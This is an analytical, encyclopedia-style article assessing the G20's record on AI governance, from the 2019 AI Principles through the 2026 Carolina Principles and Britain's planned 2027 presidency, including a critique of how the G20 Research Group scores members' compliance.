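# Criticisms and assessments of the G20's effectiveness on AI governance

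## What the G20 has agreed on AI and how it reaches agreement

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum in which 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union try to coordinate economic policy and, increasingly, other cross-border matters, including artificial intelligence (AI). Members adopted a short set of non-binding AI Principles in 2019, and almost every presidency since has returned to the subject. Critics, defenders and would-be reformers disagree about what this work has achieved. Part of their disagreement comes from how the G20 makes decisions and has little to do with AI.

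### A forum without a treaty or a staff

The G20 has no founding treaty. It began as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors during the Asian financial crisis of the 1990s, and heads of state and government joined during the 2008 crisis. Bradlow's 2025 explainer, *The G20*, calls it essentially a self-appointed group, though one whose members account for about 67 per cent of the world's population and 85 per cent of its output.

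The G20 has no permanent secretariat either. One member holds the presidency for a year, and its officials organise and chair more than 100 meetings, with help from the previous and next holders (the three are called the "troika"). Each leader also appoints a personal representative, known as a sherpa, to negotiate throughout the year. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, a study of how the G20 is organised, treats the troika and the sherpas as substitutes for the central staff that a formal organisation would have.

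G20 meetings run on two tracks, one for finance ministries and central banks and the other overseen by the sherpas. The sherpa track covers subjects from agriculture to education, and its work on the digital economy has produced most of the G20's texts on AI. A working group starts from an "issues note" that the presidency prepares. Deputies then narrow the disagreements, and ministers negotiate a text. The ministers' texts contribute to the declaration that leaders issue at the annual summit.

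Whoever writes the issues notes has considerable influence over what members discuss. In 2024, Brazil had digital ministers discuss AI as a matter of sustainable development and reducing inequality. The United States holds the presidency in 2026. On the eve of a ministers' meeting that September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that the US government would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. But much unfinished business carries over from year to year, and no presidency can adopt a joint text alone.

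The G20 adopts joint texts by consensus, meaning that no member objects. A single government can therefore strike out a sentence, and drafters often save one by softening it until no member is willing to block it. When softer wording does not help, the presidency can issue a text in its own name, called a chair's statement or chair's summary. Unlike a joint declaration, which commits every member politically, this text is the host's account of the meeting, and other governments can disown parts of it.

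The label "chair's statement" is a poor guide to how much members disagreed. Finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September 2026, and their meeting ended with a chair's statement. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks the forum, attributes this outcome to China's dissent. According to a footnote in the G20 (2026) text, every other member present agreed to the statement, and China objected to four paragraphs. Those paragraphs cover the state of the world economy, imbalances between surplus and deficit countries, and sovereign debt, and they do not mention AI.

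Something similar happened in Bali in 2022. Indonesia's digital minister, Johnny Plate, wrote to colleagues in a G20 (2022) letter that they had reached no consensus on issuing a declaration, so the presidency would publish a chair's summary. Yet ANTARA's *G20 DEMM yields consensus on three DEWG issues* (2022) records that Plate had told reporters that members agreed on all the substantive digital content. One meeting can also produce both an agreed text and a chair's text. At Tsukuba, Japan, in 2019, ministers adopted the AI Principles as part of a joint statement, while the chairs put many ministers' "serious concerns" about trade tensions into a separate statement, reprinted in Ibaraki Prefecture's *G20 茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合* (2020).

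### Soft law

Even a joint declaration is only what lawyers call soft law, meaning norms that governments agree on without legally binding themselves, so a breach carries no penalty. In *The G20 and Global AI Governance*, Radu (2024) sorts 28 international AI initiatives on a scale from soft to hard. Treaties and legislation, such as the EU's AI Act, are at the hard end. Expert bodies, action plans and monitoring tools, which leave some permanent structure in place after a meeting ends, are in the middle. The soft end is "modelling", Radu's term for non-binding commitments by which governments or others announce a position or try to prompt others to act. Radu puts the 2023 G20 leaders' declaration in this category.

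Governments can negotiate soft law faster than a treaty and adapt it more easily, and states that would never ratify the same convention can endorse the same soft-law text. How much they then act on it varies widely. The privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, are no more binding than anything the G20 issues, but according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*, they underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, but by mid-2024, according to Radu, fewer than a quarter had put the proposed policy tools into practice.

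### The AI Principles of 2019

The G20 drew its AI Principles from the OECD's, which were adopted on 22 May 2019, according to Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). On 9 June, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers attached the G20 principles as an annex to their Tsukuba statement, with a footnote acknowledging the OECD as the source. This brought the OECD's language to non-member governments, including China, India and Russia.

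Section 1 of the annex, as the G20 (2019) published it, contains five principles for "stakeholders" and "AI actors", which in practice means mainly the people and organisations that develop, deploy and operate AI systems:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by including underrepresented populations and reducing inequalities.
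2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as room for human decision.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it affects badly should get enough plain information to challenge the outcome.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage.
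5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

Nearly every line contains a "should", and many add that the measure must be appropriate to the context.

Section 2 also has five items, all addressed to governments. They should invest in research and open datasets; foster the infrastructure and data-sharing arrangements that trustworthy AI needs; review their regulations and let firms test systems in controlled settings; train people and support workers whom AI displaces; and cooperate with one another, including on technical standards. The last item includes a recommendation that governments develop internationally comparable metrics and gather evidence on how far they have carried out the principles.

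The two sections do not have the same standing. In the annex's opening sentence, the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1 but only "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2. Diplomats choose these verbs with care, and to take note of a text is only to acknowledge that it exists. In 2019, ministers therefore backed the principles, which mostly concern other people's conduct, but only acknowledged the recommendations, which concern their own. In the main text of the G20 (2019) ministerial statement, they described the recommendations as guidance for policy makers to consider.

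A year later, in the G20 (2020) declaration from Riyadh, digital ministers closed much of that gap by supporting both sections by name and each committing to advance the Principles "in accordance with national priorities". That wording lets each government decide how far and how fast to go. The ministers also attached examples of national policies. According to an accompanying note, listing a policy did not imply that members endorsed it, and few of the policies had existed long enough to evaluate.

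### From Buenos Aires to Miami

The G20's main steps on AI, with the country holding the presidency in brackets, are these:

- December 2018, Buenos Aires (Argentina). Leaders made the future of work a priority in the G20 (2018) declaration. They promised to support people through technological change, according to the background that Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, give.
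- June 2019, Tsukuba and Osaka (Japan). Ministers adopted the AI Principles on 9 June, and on 29 June leaders "welcomed" them in a declaration that "The World and Japan" Database (2019) preserves.
- July and November 2020, Riyadh (Saudi Arabia). Ministers extended their support to both sections of the Principles, and leaders promised further discussion with business, civil society and other interested groups.
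- August and October 2021, Trieste and Rome (Italy). Digital ministers committed in the G20 (2021) declaration to carry the Principles further, with special attention to small firms and start-ups, and leaders followed them in Rome.
- September 2022, Bali (Indonesia). Digital ministers concentrated on connectivity, skills and cross-border data flows, the three topics that Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications' *Press Release on the Outcomes of the G20 Digital Economy Ministers’ Meeting* (2022) lists, and the presidency issued its chair's summary.
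- September 2023, New Delhi (India). Leaders reaffirmed the Principles and undertook to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". They also favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.
- September and November 2024, Maceió and Rio de Janeiro (Brazil). Digital ministers reaffirmed both the Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation in the G20 (2024) declaration, and warned that AI could widen digital divides within and between countries. Leaders made further commitments on AI in Rio.
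- November 2025, Johannesburg (South Africa). Leaders reaffirmed the Principles in the G20 (2025) declaration, recognised the need to hear developed and developing countries alike, and welcomed a voluntary AI for Africa initiative.
- September 2026, Chapel Hill (United States). Ministers adopted the Carolina Principles, which favour existing sector-by-sector rules over new regulation of emerging technologies.
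- December 2026, Miami (United States). Leaders are to meet on 14 and 15 December at the Trump National Doral resort, as Ceballos (2026), in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, reports, and the hosts will put the Carolina Principles to them for formal adoption, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026) reported that the sherpas were already negotiating the Miami text in early October, when they discussed a draft declaration at their third meeting of the year, held in Washington.

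The G20's wording on the 2019 Principles changed over these years. Leaders welcomed them in Osaka, ministers supported them in Riyadh, and ministers and leaders later reaffirmed them. The G20 (2026) ministers' statement from Chapel Hill mentions them once, in a passage about the use of AI in public services, where ministers "acknowledge" them as part of the G20's previous work on AI. The ministers also called on members to develop their own policies and to preserve national sovereignty in governing emerging technologies, but they did not withdraw anything that earlier meetings had agreed.

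### Three meanings of "effective"

People who argue about whether the G20 is effective on AI often judge it by different standards. For some, the test is whether members can agree on a text at all. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented the Chapel Hill statement in these terms. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes him stressing that "all 20 countries" had agreed and that getting there had taken "an enormous amount of work". By this standard, a joint declaration is a success and a chair's summary is at most a partial one, whatever governments do afterwards.

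Others judge the G20 by whether members change their laws, budgets or conduct after agreeing on a text. Bradlow writes that participating states usually carry out most, but not all, of what they agree at a summit. This claim is about the G20's work in general, and evidence on AI has to come from AI commitments. The G20 Research Group tries to provide that evidence with its compliance scores. Even when a government does exactly what a declaration asks, the declaration may not be the cause, since the government may have planned the measure before the summit.

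Effectiveness can also mean inclusion, both in who has a say in the text and in who gains from what follows. The Lowy Institute's *G20 rebutting some misconceptions* notes that more than 90 per cent of countries are not members. It argues that this should not be a major concern, because the G20's main business is whether its members' own economic policies add up to sustainable global growth. That argument suits a forum for coordinating large economies' policies, but it fits less well with the promise to share the benefits of AI equitably, which G20 leaders made in New Delhi and repeated in Johannesburg. Many of the people whom the promise concerns live in countries without a seat of their own. The African Union's admission gave its members a collective voice, but it also added another party whose objection can stop a joint text.

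## Critics, defenders and reformers on agreements that bind no one

Critics, defenders and reformers all accept that nobody can enforce the G20's AI texts. Critics infer from this that the texts achieve little, while defenders think they work slowly and by means other than enforcement. Reformers think the texts might work if the G20 had a permanent body to look after them.

### Three views of the same texts

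The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues in *Globale Ordnungspolitik in der Krise* that G20 members once agreed on measures with timetables but now mostly issue vague declarations of intent. It blames the G20's expanded agenda. Since the 2010 Seoul summit, the G20 has added climate, corruption, data policy, food, health and other subjects to its original focus on finance. Members' policies align less well across this wider range, so the final documents are symbolically broader but less effective.

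The critics' complaints reinforce one another in the case of AI. Governments risk little by signing, the need for consensus removes anything a member would find burdensome, and members can easily endorse what remains again the following year. But the claim that the G20 has declined doesn't fit its work on AI well, because its AI commitments were weak from the start. The 2019 Principles had no deadlines or targets.

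The best-documented defence is *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025), which analyses 71 official G20 documents from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. Where these documents deal with governing AI, they never use the language of competition, race or rivalry. In 2023, for instance, members noted the economic damage from the war in Ukraine and still pledged to cooperate on AI. Turobov concludes that the G20 has deliberately kept AI separate from its members' other disputes, while successive presidencies added their own topics: Germany financial services, Argentina education, Italy labour rights and Brazil bias in hiring software. Turobov argues that even where there is little practical collaboration, the accumulated language limits what governments can later propose, gives regulators common reference points and builds an institutional memory for use "when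 tensions ease". The research project behind the study, AIxGeo (2026), goes further and calls the G20 a "diplomatic hub" that forces rivals to agree on minimum standards and so keeps the international system from breaking.

The finding is less surprising than it looks, because the United States and China must both approve a joint text and neither is likely to sign a sentence that treats the other as a competitor. A study of the wording can therefore show that diplomats kept rivalry out of the documents, but communiqués are poor evidence of whether governments kept it out of their AI policies. Turobov also concedes that the texts leave ownership, profits and market power in AI largely unexamined, which are the questions on which members have most to lose.

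Lawyers can offer a more practical defence. A norm that binds no government can still supply a definition for a statute, a condition for a public contract, or a standard for a court deciding whether a firm took reasonable care. Defenders can cite the OECD's privacy guidelines, which have long influenced national legislation. Some of the sharpest criticism of the G20's latest work also assumes that non-binding texts can affect national policy. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, observes that the G20 cannot compel anyone, yet national governments cite its language when they act at home. Critics who fear that a G20 text will discourage regulation must therefore accept that an earlier text could have encouraged it.

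Reformers accept much of what both critics and defenders argue. Around 2020 the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network, published a policy brief for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises each G20 presidency. The brief proposed a G20 Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which would be a permanent body with a charter and co-chairs who rotate each year. The committee would bring together heads of state and government and important non-state representatives. Advisory and working groups would support it, along with an observatory that tracks AI and warns early of threats.

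None of these bodies would write or enforce rules. The committee would work out how the rules of many organisations fit together, point out gaps and conflicts, connect the G20's task forces with outside institutions, and help prepare international agreements. A separate secretariat would give civil society groups and countries outside the G20 a regular way into official discussions. The brief also puts AI security on the agenda, from cyberattacks to autonomous weapons, although the G20 generally leaves security to others.

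The brief itself raises the main objection. Observers credit the G20's survival to its informality, which lets powerful governments talk without first agreeing on a charter, a budget and voting rules. In response, the brief limits the new formal arrangements to AI, leaves room for members to disagree, and suggests starting with a voluntary forum that would require no reform. It also predicts resistance from large powers that fear losing influence and from businesses that value their informal access.

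That reply does not solve the hardest problem. The committee could exist only with the consent of the governments whose disagreements it is meant to manage, and any one of them could refuse. It would also have no power to enforce agreements, so it would not answer the complaint about enforcement. It could provide continuity, with staff assigned to follow up on the previous summit's promises. South Africa's AI task force of 2025 came closer to the idea than anything before it, but it belonged to a single presidency. The United States, as the next host, worked through an innovation working group instead.

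A less ambitious reform would be to stop seeking unanimity. World Commerce Review's *Preparing for a new G20 alignment* predicts that differences between American, European and other regulation will make universal agreement unlikely, and that progress will come from "coalitions of the willing" on matters such as AI safety and data standards. A coalition inside the G20 could move faster than the whole group, but governments that already agree can meet elsewhere, such as in the G7. The G20's particular attraction is that it includes China, India and the United States.

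### From New Delhi to Chapel Hill

The charge of repetition is easy to check because the texts are public. The table compares the AI passages in two declarations by G20 leaders with the statement ministers adopted in September 2026.

| | New Delhi, 2023 (leaders) | Johannesburg, 2025 (leaders) | Chapel Hill, 2026 (ministers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 AI Principles | Reaffirm | Reaffirm | Acknowledge, as part of previous work |
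| International talks | "further discussions on international governance for AI" | "further discussions to unlock the full potential of AI" | Members make their own policies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions" |
| Regulation | A "pro-innovation" approach | One of twelve matters that "must be addressed" | Existing rules where appropriate, new ones for gaps |
| Rights | Human rights | Human rights | "Fundamental freedoms" |
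| Developing countries | A promise to share AI's benefits equitably | The same promise, plus computing power, training and data for Africa | One mention, on intellectual property |

Critics are right about much of this. The Johannesburg list of issues governments must address, from transparency to bias, is the New Delhi list with data governance added. The promise to share benefits and reduce risks is also almost unchanged.

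In New Delhi, leaders promised to promote discussions "on international governance for AI", words that the G20 Research Group quotes in the commitment it chose to monitor. The most telling difference two years later is that the corresponding sentence in the G20 declaration omits them. Leaders did "recall" the New Delhi and Rio commitments, so they withdrew nothing, but they did not restate the promise. The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit, so the omission is hard to blame on an American veto there, though drafters may have trimmed the sentence earlier in the hope of keeping American support.

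In Johannesburg, leaders also went modestly beyond the 2023 text. They recognised a role for the United Nations in AI cooperation, noted a new UNESCO facility that advises governments on AI policy, and encouraged voluntary contributions of money and technical help to African AI.

The break in 2026 is larger. In their Chapel Hill statement, G20 ministers wrote of building "sovereign policy frameworks" and using them to "strengthen national competitiveness". This is close to the vocabulary that Turobov found missing from nine years of documents. The ministers also wrote of voluntary international cooperation, and they did not declare an AI race. Still, a new host easily changed the cooperative wording that defenders regard as a slowly built asset. Part of the contrast may arise because innovation ministers have a narrower brief than heads of government, so the leaders' text from Miami will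 be a fairer comparison.

### Consensus among those present

The past fifteen months have also tested the rule that one objection stops a joint text. In September 2025 the United States rejected the declaration that digital ministers were due to adopt in Cape Town. South Africa instead issued one chair's statement on the digital economy on 29 September and another, from its AI task force, the next day. The second, *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (G20, 2025), attributes most of its views to "the meeting" and does not mention the American refusal. It uses "we" in a few places, though, as a joint declaration would.

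In November, leaders in Johannesburg reused the Cape Town text's section on African AI almost word for word, but with weaker verbs. They changed "We will promote access to computing power" to "encourage the promotion of" such access, and they only noted UNESCO's advisory facility, which the Cape Town meeting had welcomed. The substance therefore survived the failure to agree in September, in a declaration that leaders adopted without the member that had refused the earlier text.

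Chatham House's *How the US could leverage its G20 presidency* (2025) judged that the declaration landed "with minimal effect", because the boycott showed how much the forum depends on American engagement. By contrast, *The UK Should Be the G20’s Bridge Builder*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), calls the declaration "no routine communiqué" and counts responsible AI governance among the priorities it advanced. The sceptics have the stronger case on AI, because the United States is home to most of the largest AI companies, and a text that its government shunned can hardly shape how that government treats them.

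The same reasoning weakens the consensus of 2026. South Africa, a founding member, was not invited to the first sherpa meeting of the American presidency, and Deutsche Afrika Stiftung's *Press Review CW 51/2025* (2025) reported that, as things then stood, it was also excluded from every later one. South Africa suspended its G20 activities for the year. This is hard to reconcile with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claim of agreement among "all 20 countries". The documents describe their signatories more carefully, as the leaders "who gathered in Johannesburg" in 2025 and the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill" in 2026. In both years the host obtained a consensus of those present while a member with strong reasons to object was absent.

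### The Carolina Principles

Commentators had expected little agreement under the American presidency. Romero and Patrick (2025), in *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First*, predicted a dramatic turn away from the agenda set by four consecutive emerging-economy presidencies. Kastrop and Mishra, in *The G20 in Transition*, warned that the ideological shift could fracture an "already thin" consensus. Chatham House thought Washington was unlikely to prioritize consensus but might embrace the G20 as a club for making deals. The agenda did change as predicted, but the hosts sought and secured a joint text on AI.

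*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) set out 24 aims in three parts that follow a technology from the laboratory to everyday use. AI does not appear by name in any of them. Under the first part, on research, governments should fund basic science, attract private money, cut paperwork for grants and help publicly funded inventions reach the market. The second part covers testing in "regulatory sandboxes", where firms try products under supervision with some rules suspended, and public purchasing that gives new products their first customers. (The 2019 recommendations to governments had already included controlled testing.) The third part, on adoption, contains the clauses that caused the argument.

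One of these clauses commits ministers to "apply existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks", where appropriate, so that a regulator who knows medicines or aircraft also handles the AI used in them. The next would limit new regulation to "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address" and have governments fill gaps without duplicating protections. Ministers also undertake to weigh what is lost when adoption is delayed or forgone, and to update existing rules that no longer suit the technology, which could equally mean tightening or loosening them. The sovereignty clause in the preamble, which applies to all these commitments, calls on members to develop their own policies.

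American officials presented the result as a victory for restraint. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said on 1 September that signatories had agreed to avoid entirely new AI regulations and to write rules only for "novel" situations, Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters. He said that China had signed, but did not hand out the text. According to Gökkoyun's *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (2026), he also told delegates that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators. Lutnick spoke of "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

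The published wording is milder than the announcement. It does not forbid any regulation, and it lets each government decide what counts as novel. Washington had wanted members to rule out new AI oversight bodies, but neither the principles nor the accompanying statement does so. Other members seem to have given Washington a text it could celebrate without making the commitment it had asked for.

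European officials could therefore sign without changing course. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, argued at the meeting that the European and American systems were converging. Americans reach similar safeguards through state laws and lawsuits, Virkkunen told Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), and the contrast is not "so like black and white". Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, compared this claim with the week's events. On 31 August the Commission placed ChatGPT under the stricter tier of the EU's Digital Services Act. On 1 September, as Kratsios was launching the principles, it sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers. European lawyers could also argue that the AI Act is now one of the existing legal frameworks on which ministers had agreed to rely.

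Critics question whose interests the principles serve. Rozen and Whittington note that American goals largely match those of the biggest AI companies, which are nearly all American and want either fewer rules or a hand in writing them. Industry was well represented. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the ministers to set up safety tests for AI systems.

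Washington's case is weaker because it had not resolved at home the question it wanted the G20 to settle. While American officials were urging restraint abroad, the administration was debating a new AI regulator, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). One option was a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The White House had also completed, but not published, a framework for reviewing some advanced models before release. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the president, opposed a new regulator and told the ministers that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

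Limiting new rules is a legitimate goal for a diplomatic agreement. In November 2008, G20 leaders promised to raise no new trade barriers for twelve months, and anyone could see when a government broke that promise. There is also a reasonable case for limiting rules, since overlapping ones burden small firms most and delays to useful medical products harm the people who need them. But a general-purpose AI model works in every sector at once, so no sector regulator is responsible for the whole model, and agencies with few AI specialists may struggle to oversee even their own part of it.

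The Carolina Principles are a very weak limit on regulation because almost any conduct satisfies them. A parliament that passes a sweeping AI law can say that AI raises novel considerations, and one that does nothing can say that existing law suffices. The text is still a negotiating success, especially because China signed it. If the principles have an effect, it will be the one Stan describes, in which a minister who does not want to regulate cites them as a reason not to.

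### Britain's plan for 2027

Britain holds the next presidency and intends to take a different approach to AI. In November 2025, the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* listed the summit's themes as growth, trade and investment. But in September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that AI would be at the centre of the British presidency, which would seek a common set of global principles and standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker".

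By 30 November the plan had become the proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention in AI systems, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). That is more specific than anything in the 2019 Principles, and an outsider could check whether a country has a system for reporting incidents.

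It will also be harder to agree. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees an opportunity for Britain to lead efforts to prevent a loss of control over powerful AI, but only if the United States and China take part. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Its headline uses the phrase "coalition of the willing", the fallback that some reformers already recommend.

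The Carolina Principles do not necessarily prevent Britain from seeking rules on the loss of control of AI systems. Ministers accepted new rules for problems that existing law cannot handle, and British negotiators can argue that loss of control is such a problem. The sovereignty clause will be a bigger obstacle if Britain wants common standards and other members prefer their own.

The British plan also carries a domestic risk. The government means to seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard could make the eventual law more useful, since AI companies work across borders. But if the talks drag on or end in another chair's statement, Britain will have delayed an enforceable law to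 pursue a text that cannot be enforced.

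## Whether members carry out what they agree

Nobody can force G20 members to keep their promises on AI, so the obvious way to judge those promises is to check what members did afterward. The G20 Research Group has done this for two AI commitments. Members averaged 73 per cent compliance with one from the 2021 Rome summit and 100 per cent with one from the 2023 New Delhi summit. The New Delhi promise was much easier to keep, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that members had become better at keeping their promises.

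### How the group scores members

After each summit, the group's analysts list the commitments in the leaders' declaration, counting only specific, public and collectively agreed promises of future action. They then choose a few to track. The group listed 174 commitments from the 2024 Rio summit and tracked 13 of them (Wu and Kaur, 2025, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*). When choosing, it tries to reflect the breadth of the agenda and the host's priorities, and it favours commitments that analysts can measure and that a government could carry out at least partly within a year.

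For each commitment, the analysts define what counts as compliance. They then search public documents and news reports for relevant actions each member took before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts the average, S, into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1).

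If every member did only part of what it had promised, the average score would be 0, which converts to 50 per cent. A result of 73 per cent therefore doesn't mean that members carried out 73 per cent of a promise or that 73 per cent of them kept it.

The method's strengths are that the graders are outsiders, publish the evidence behind every score (the full Rio report runs to 1,554 pages), and invite corrections. But a score is only as strict as the rule the analysts write for each commitment, and they wrote very different rules for Rome and New Delhi.

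### From 73 to 100 per cent

In Rome, leaders promised to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups. Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov (2022), in *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed members against the Principles' five recommendations to governments, which range from investing in research to international cooperation. For full marks, a member had to take "strong action" in all five areas, and some of it had to help small firms. Strong action included spending money, amending laws and building institutions, but not declaring intentions or taking part in international discussions.

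Ten of the 20 members met this standard, among them China, India, the United States and the EU. Nine complied in part and South Africa did not comply, for an average of +0.45, or 73 per cent. Canada, Germany and South Korea scored below Argentina. Such results are possible because the rule gave 0 to a member with large programmes in four areas and nothing in the fifth, but +1 to a member with modest programmes in all five, including something for small firms.

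Argentina's entry also includes measures only loosely connected to AI. Dawe and colleagues credited the government with funding for 68 "knowledge economy" hubs and with grants for innovation in general. Two of the grant schemes date from 1 November 2021, the day after leaders issued the Rome declaration, so the summit can hardly have prompted them. The checklist also covered only what governments should do themselves. The five principles for people who build and run AI systems are meant to make those systems fairer, safer and easier to challenge, but nobody checked whether this had happened in any country.

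For New Delhi's promise to promote international cooperation and further discussions on governing AI, Raina and Batra gave full marks to any member that had done something towards each. Sharing knowledge about AI at the OECD or in another forum was enough for cooperation. To count as furthering discussions, an action had to concern norms, rules or standards for AI. Members did not have to start anything new, since the analysts defined "promote" to include support for old efforts. All 20 members that they assessed scored +1. (The group began scoring the African Union only after the Rio summit.)

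For Argentina, Raina and Batra listed a seminar on web accessibility and AI, the third in a series, and a regional conference that discussed regulation. They also listed a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus on 21 March 2024. Every other government in the Assembly could claim that resolution, including the many outside the G20 that had promised nothing in New Delhi. Argentina also took some steps of its own, such as joining, in May 2024, a group of countries that support a voluntary code of conduct for AI.

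A government that took part in talks about AI but did nothing else about it would have scored −1 under the Rome rule and could have scored +1 under the New Delhi rule. The rise from 73 to 100 per cent is therefore not evidence that members became better at implementing the AI Principles. The perfect score is probably accurate, but only as a measure of whether members kept their promise to continue talks.

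The graders also changed. Alexander Ignatov, who led the Rome analysis on AI, worked at the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration in Moscow, then the Toronto group's partner. The academy is a state institution, and Russia was among the governments being assessed, though its score on AI was only 0. The two teams have published separate reports since the New Delhi summit.

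### Rio and Johannesburg

None of the 13 Rio commitments the group tracked was about AI. The closest was a promise to work with digital platforms, such as TikTok and X, on their transparency and responsibility, for which members scored +0.57, or 79 per cent. Wu and Kaur gave full marks for a strong contribution at meetings with platforms and other interested parties, for instance by helping to reach agreement on privacy safeguards, so a government could meet the standard even if no platform disclosed anything new.

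*2025 G20 Johannesburg Summit Goals Set and Met* (Kaur and Wu, 2025) gives the summit a C+ on AI governance. The grade compares the leaders' declaration with goals that analysts had drafted in the weeks before the summit, so it does not measure whether members later complied. The analysts had hoped for a commitment to "fostering AI governance frameworks" that ensure transparency, accountability and fairness. Leaders wrote that these and other matters "must be addressed", which was close enough for a C+.

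As of 6 December 2026, the group does not appear to have published compliance scores for the AI commitments made at the Johannesburg summit. Its final report on the Rio summit came out four days before the next summit, so the Johannesburg scores may still appear before leaders meet in Miami.

In *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, Kirton (2025), the group's director, classed 70 per cent of the summit's 195 commitments as weak and found that very few contained any duty to monitor or report. He predicted that delivery was "likely to be small", partly because the United States was about to take over the presidency and had scored 27 per cent on the Rio commitments, the lowest of any member. Events since then support the prediction. Washington dropped almost all of South Africa's development agenda, according to allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's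 G20 Baton From South Africa?* (2026).

### Which promises members keep

Two AI commitments are too few to show a pattern, so researchers have to look at the G20's wider record. Rapson and Kirton, in *AI for Global Governance*, used 7,940 past assessments, each of one member's performance on one commitment, and report that members have fully met 54 per cent of their commitments. The usual average of 71 per cent is higher because it gives half credit for partial compliance.

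Rapson and Kirton then used data from 2008 to 2021 to estimate how a member's likelihood of complying changed with features of the summit and the text. The figures below are their estimates of that change.

| Feature | Change in likelihood |
|---|---|
| Ministers met before the summit | +55% |
| Ministers met after the summit | +49% |
| More binding language | +37% |
| Text mentions a date | −40% |
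| Text mentions money | −55% |

These figures are probably changes in odds rather than probability, because the same analysis gives +110 per cent for commitments on macroeconomic policy, and a 54 per cent chance cannot more than double. If so, more binding language would raise an average commitment's chance of full compliance from 54 to about 62 per cent, while a mention of money would lower it to about 35 per cent.

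A promise with a deadline is harder to keep, and a breach is easier to spot, so it would be wrong to conclude that the G20 should leave out dates and sums of money. Diplomats may also save their strongest verbs for things governments already intend to do, and ministers tend to meet about subjects their governments are already working on. Rapson and Kirton think that ministers' meetings and binding language are the features most likely to affect compliance directly, since meetings help governments share information and strong wording may create a sense of urgency. That is plausible, but correlations cannot distinguish it from the other explanations.

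All the features in the researchers' model, together with economic conditions, explained only 8.3 per cent of the variation in G20 compliance, and they acknowledge that much of the rest may come from unknown factors or chance. Their separate forecasting model correctly predicted 86 per cent of the G20 outcomes held back for testing. It could help a host spot promises that are likely to fail, but an accurate forecast does not explain why a government acted.

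None of these estimates is specific to AI. Digital commitments in general did somewhat better than the baseline, at +19 per cent. The G20's AI texts contain hardly any dates or sums of money, which is another apparent advantage for compliance, though critics consider it a weakness.

### Would governments have acted anyway?

Even a perfect compliance score does not show why a government acted. Analysts will count an AI law as compliance even if parliament passed it because voters were worried about deepfakes or because a trading partner had just passed one.

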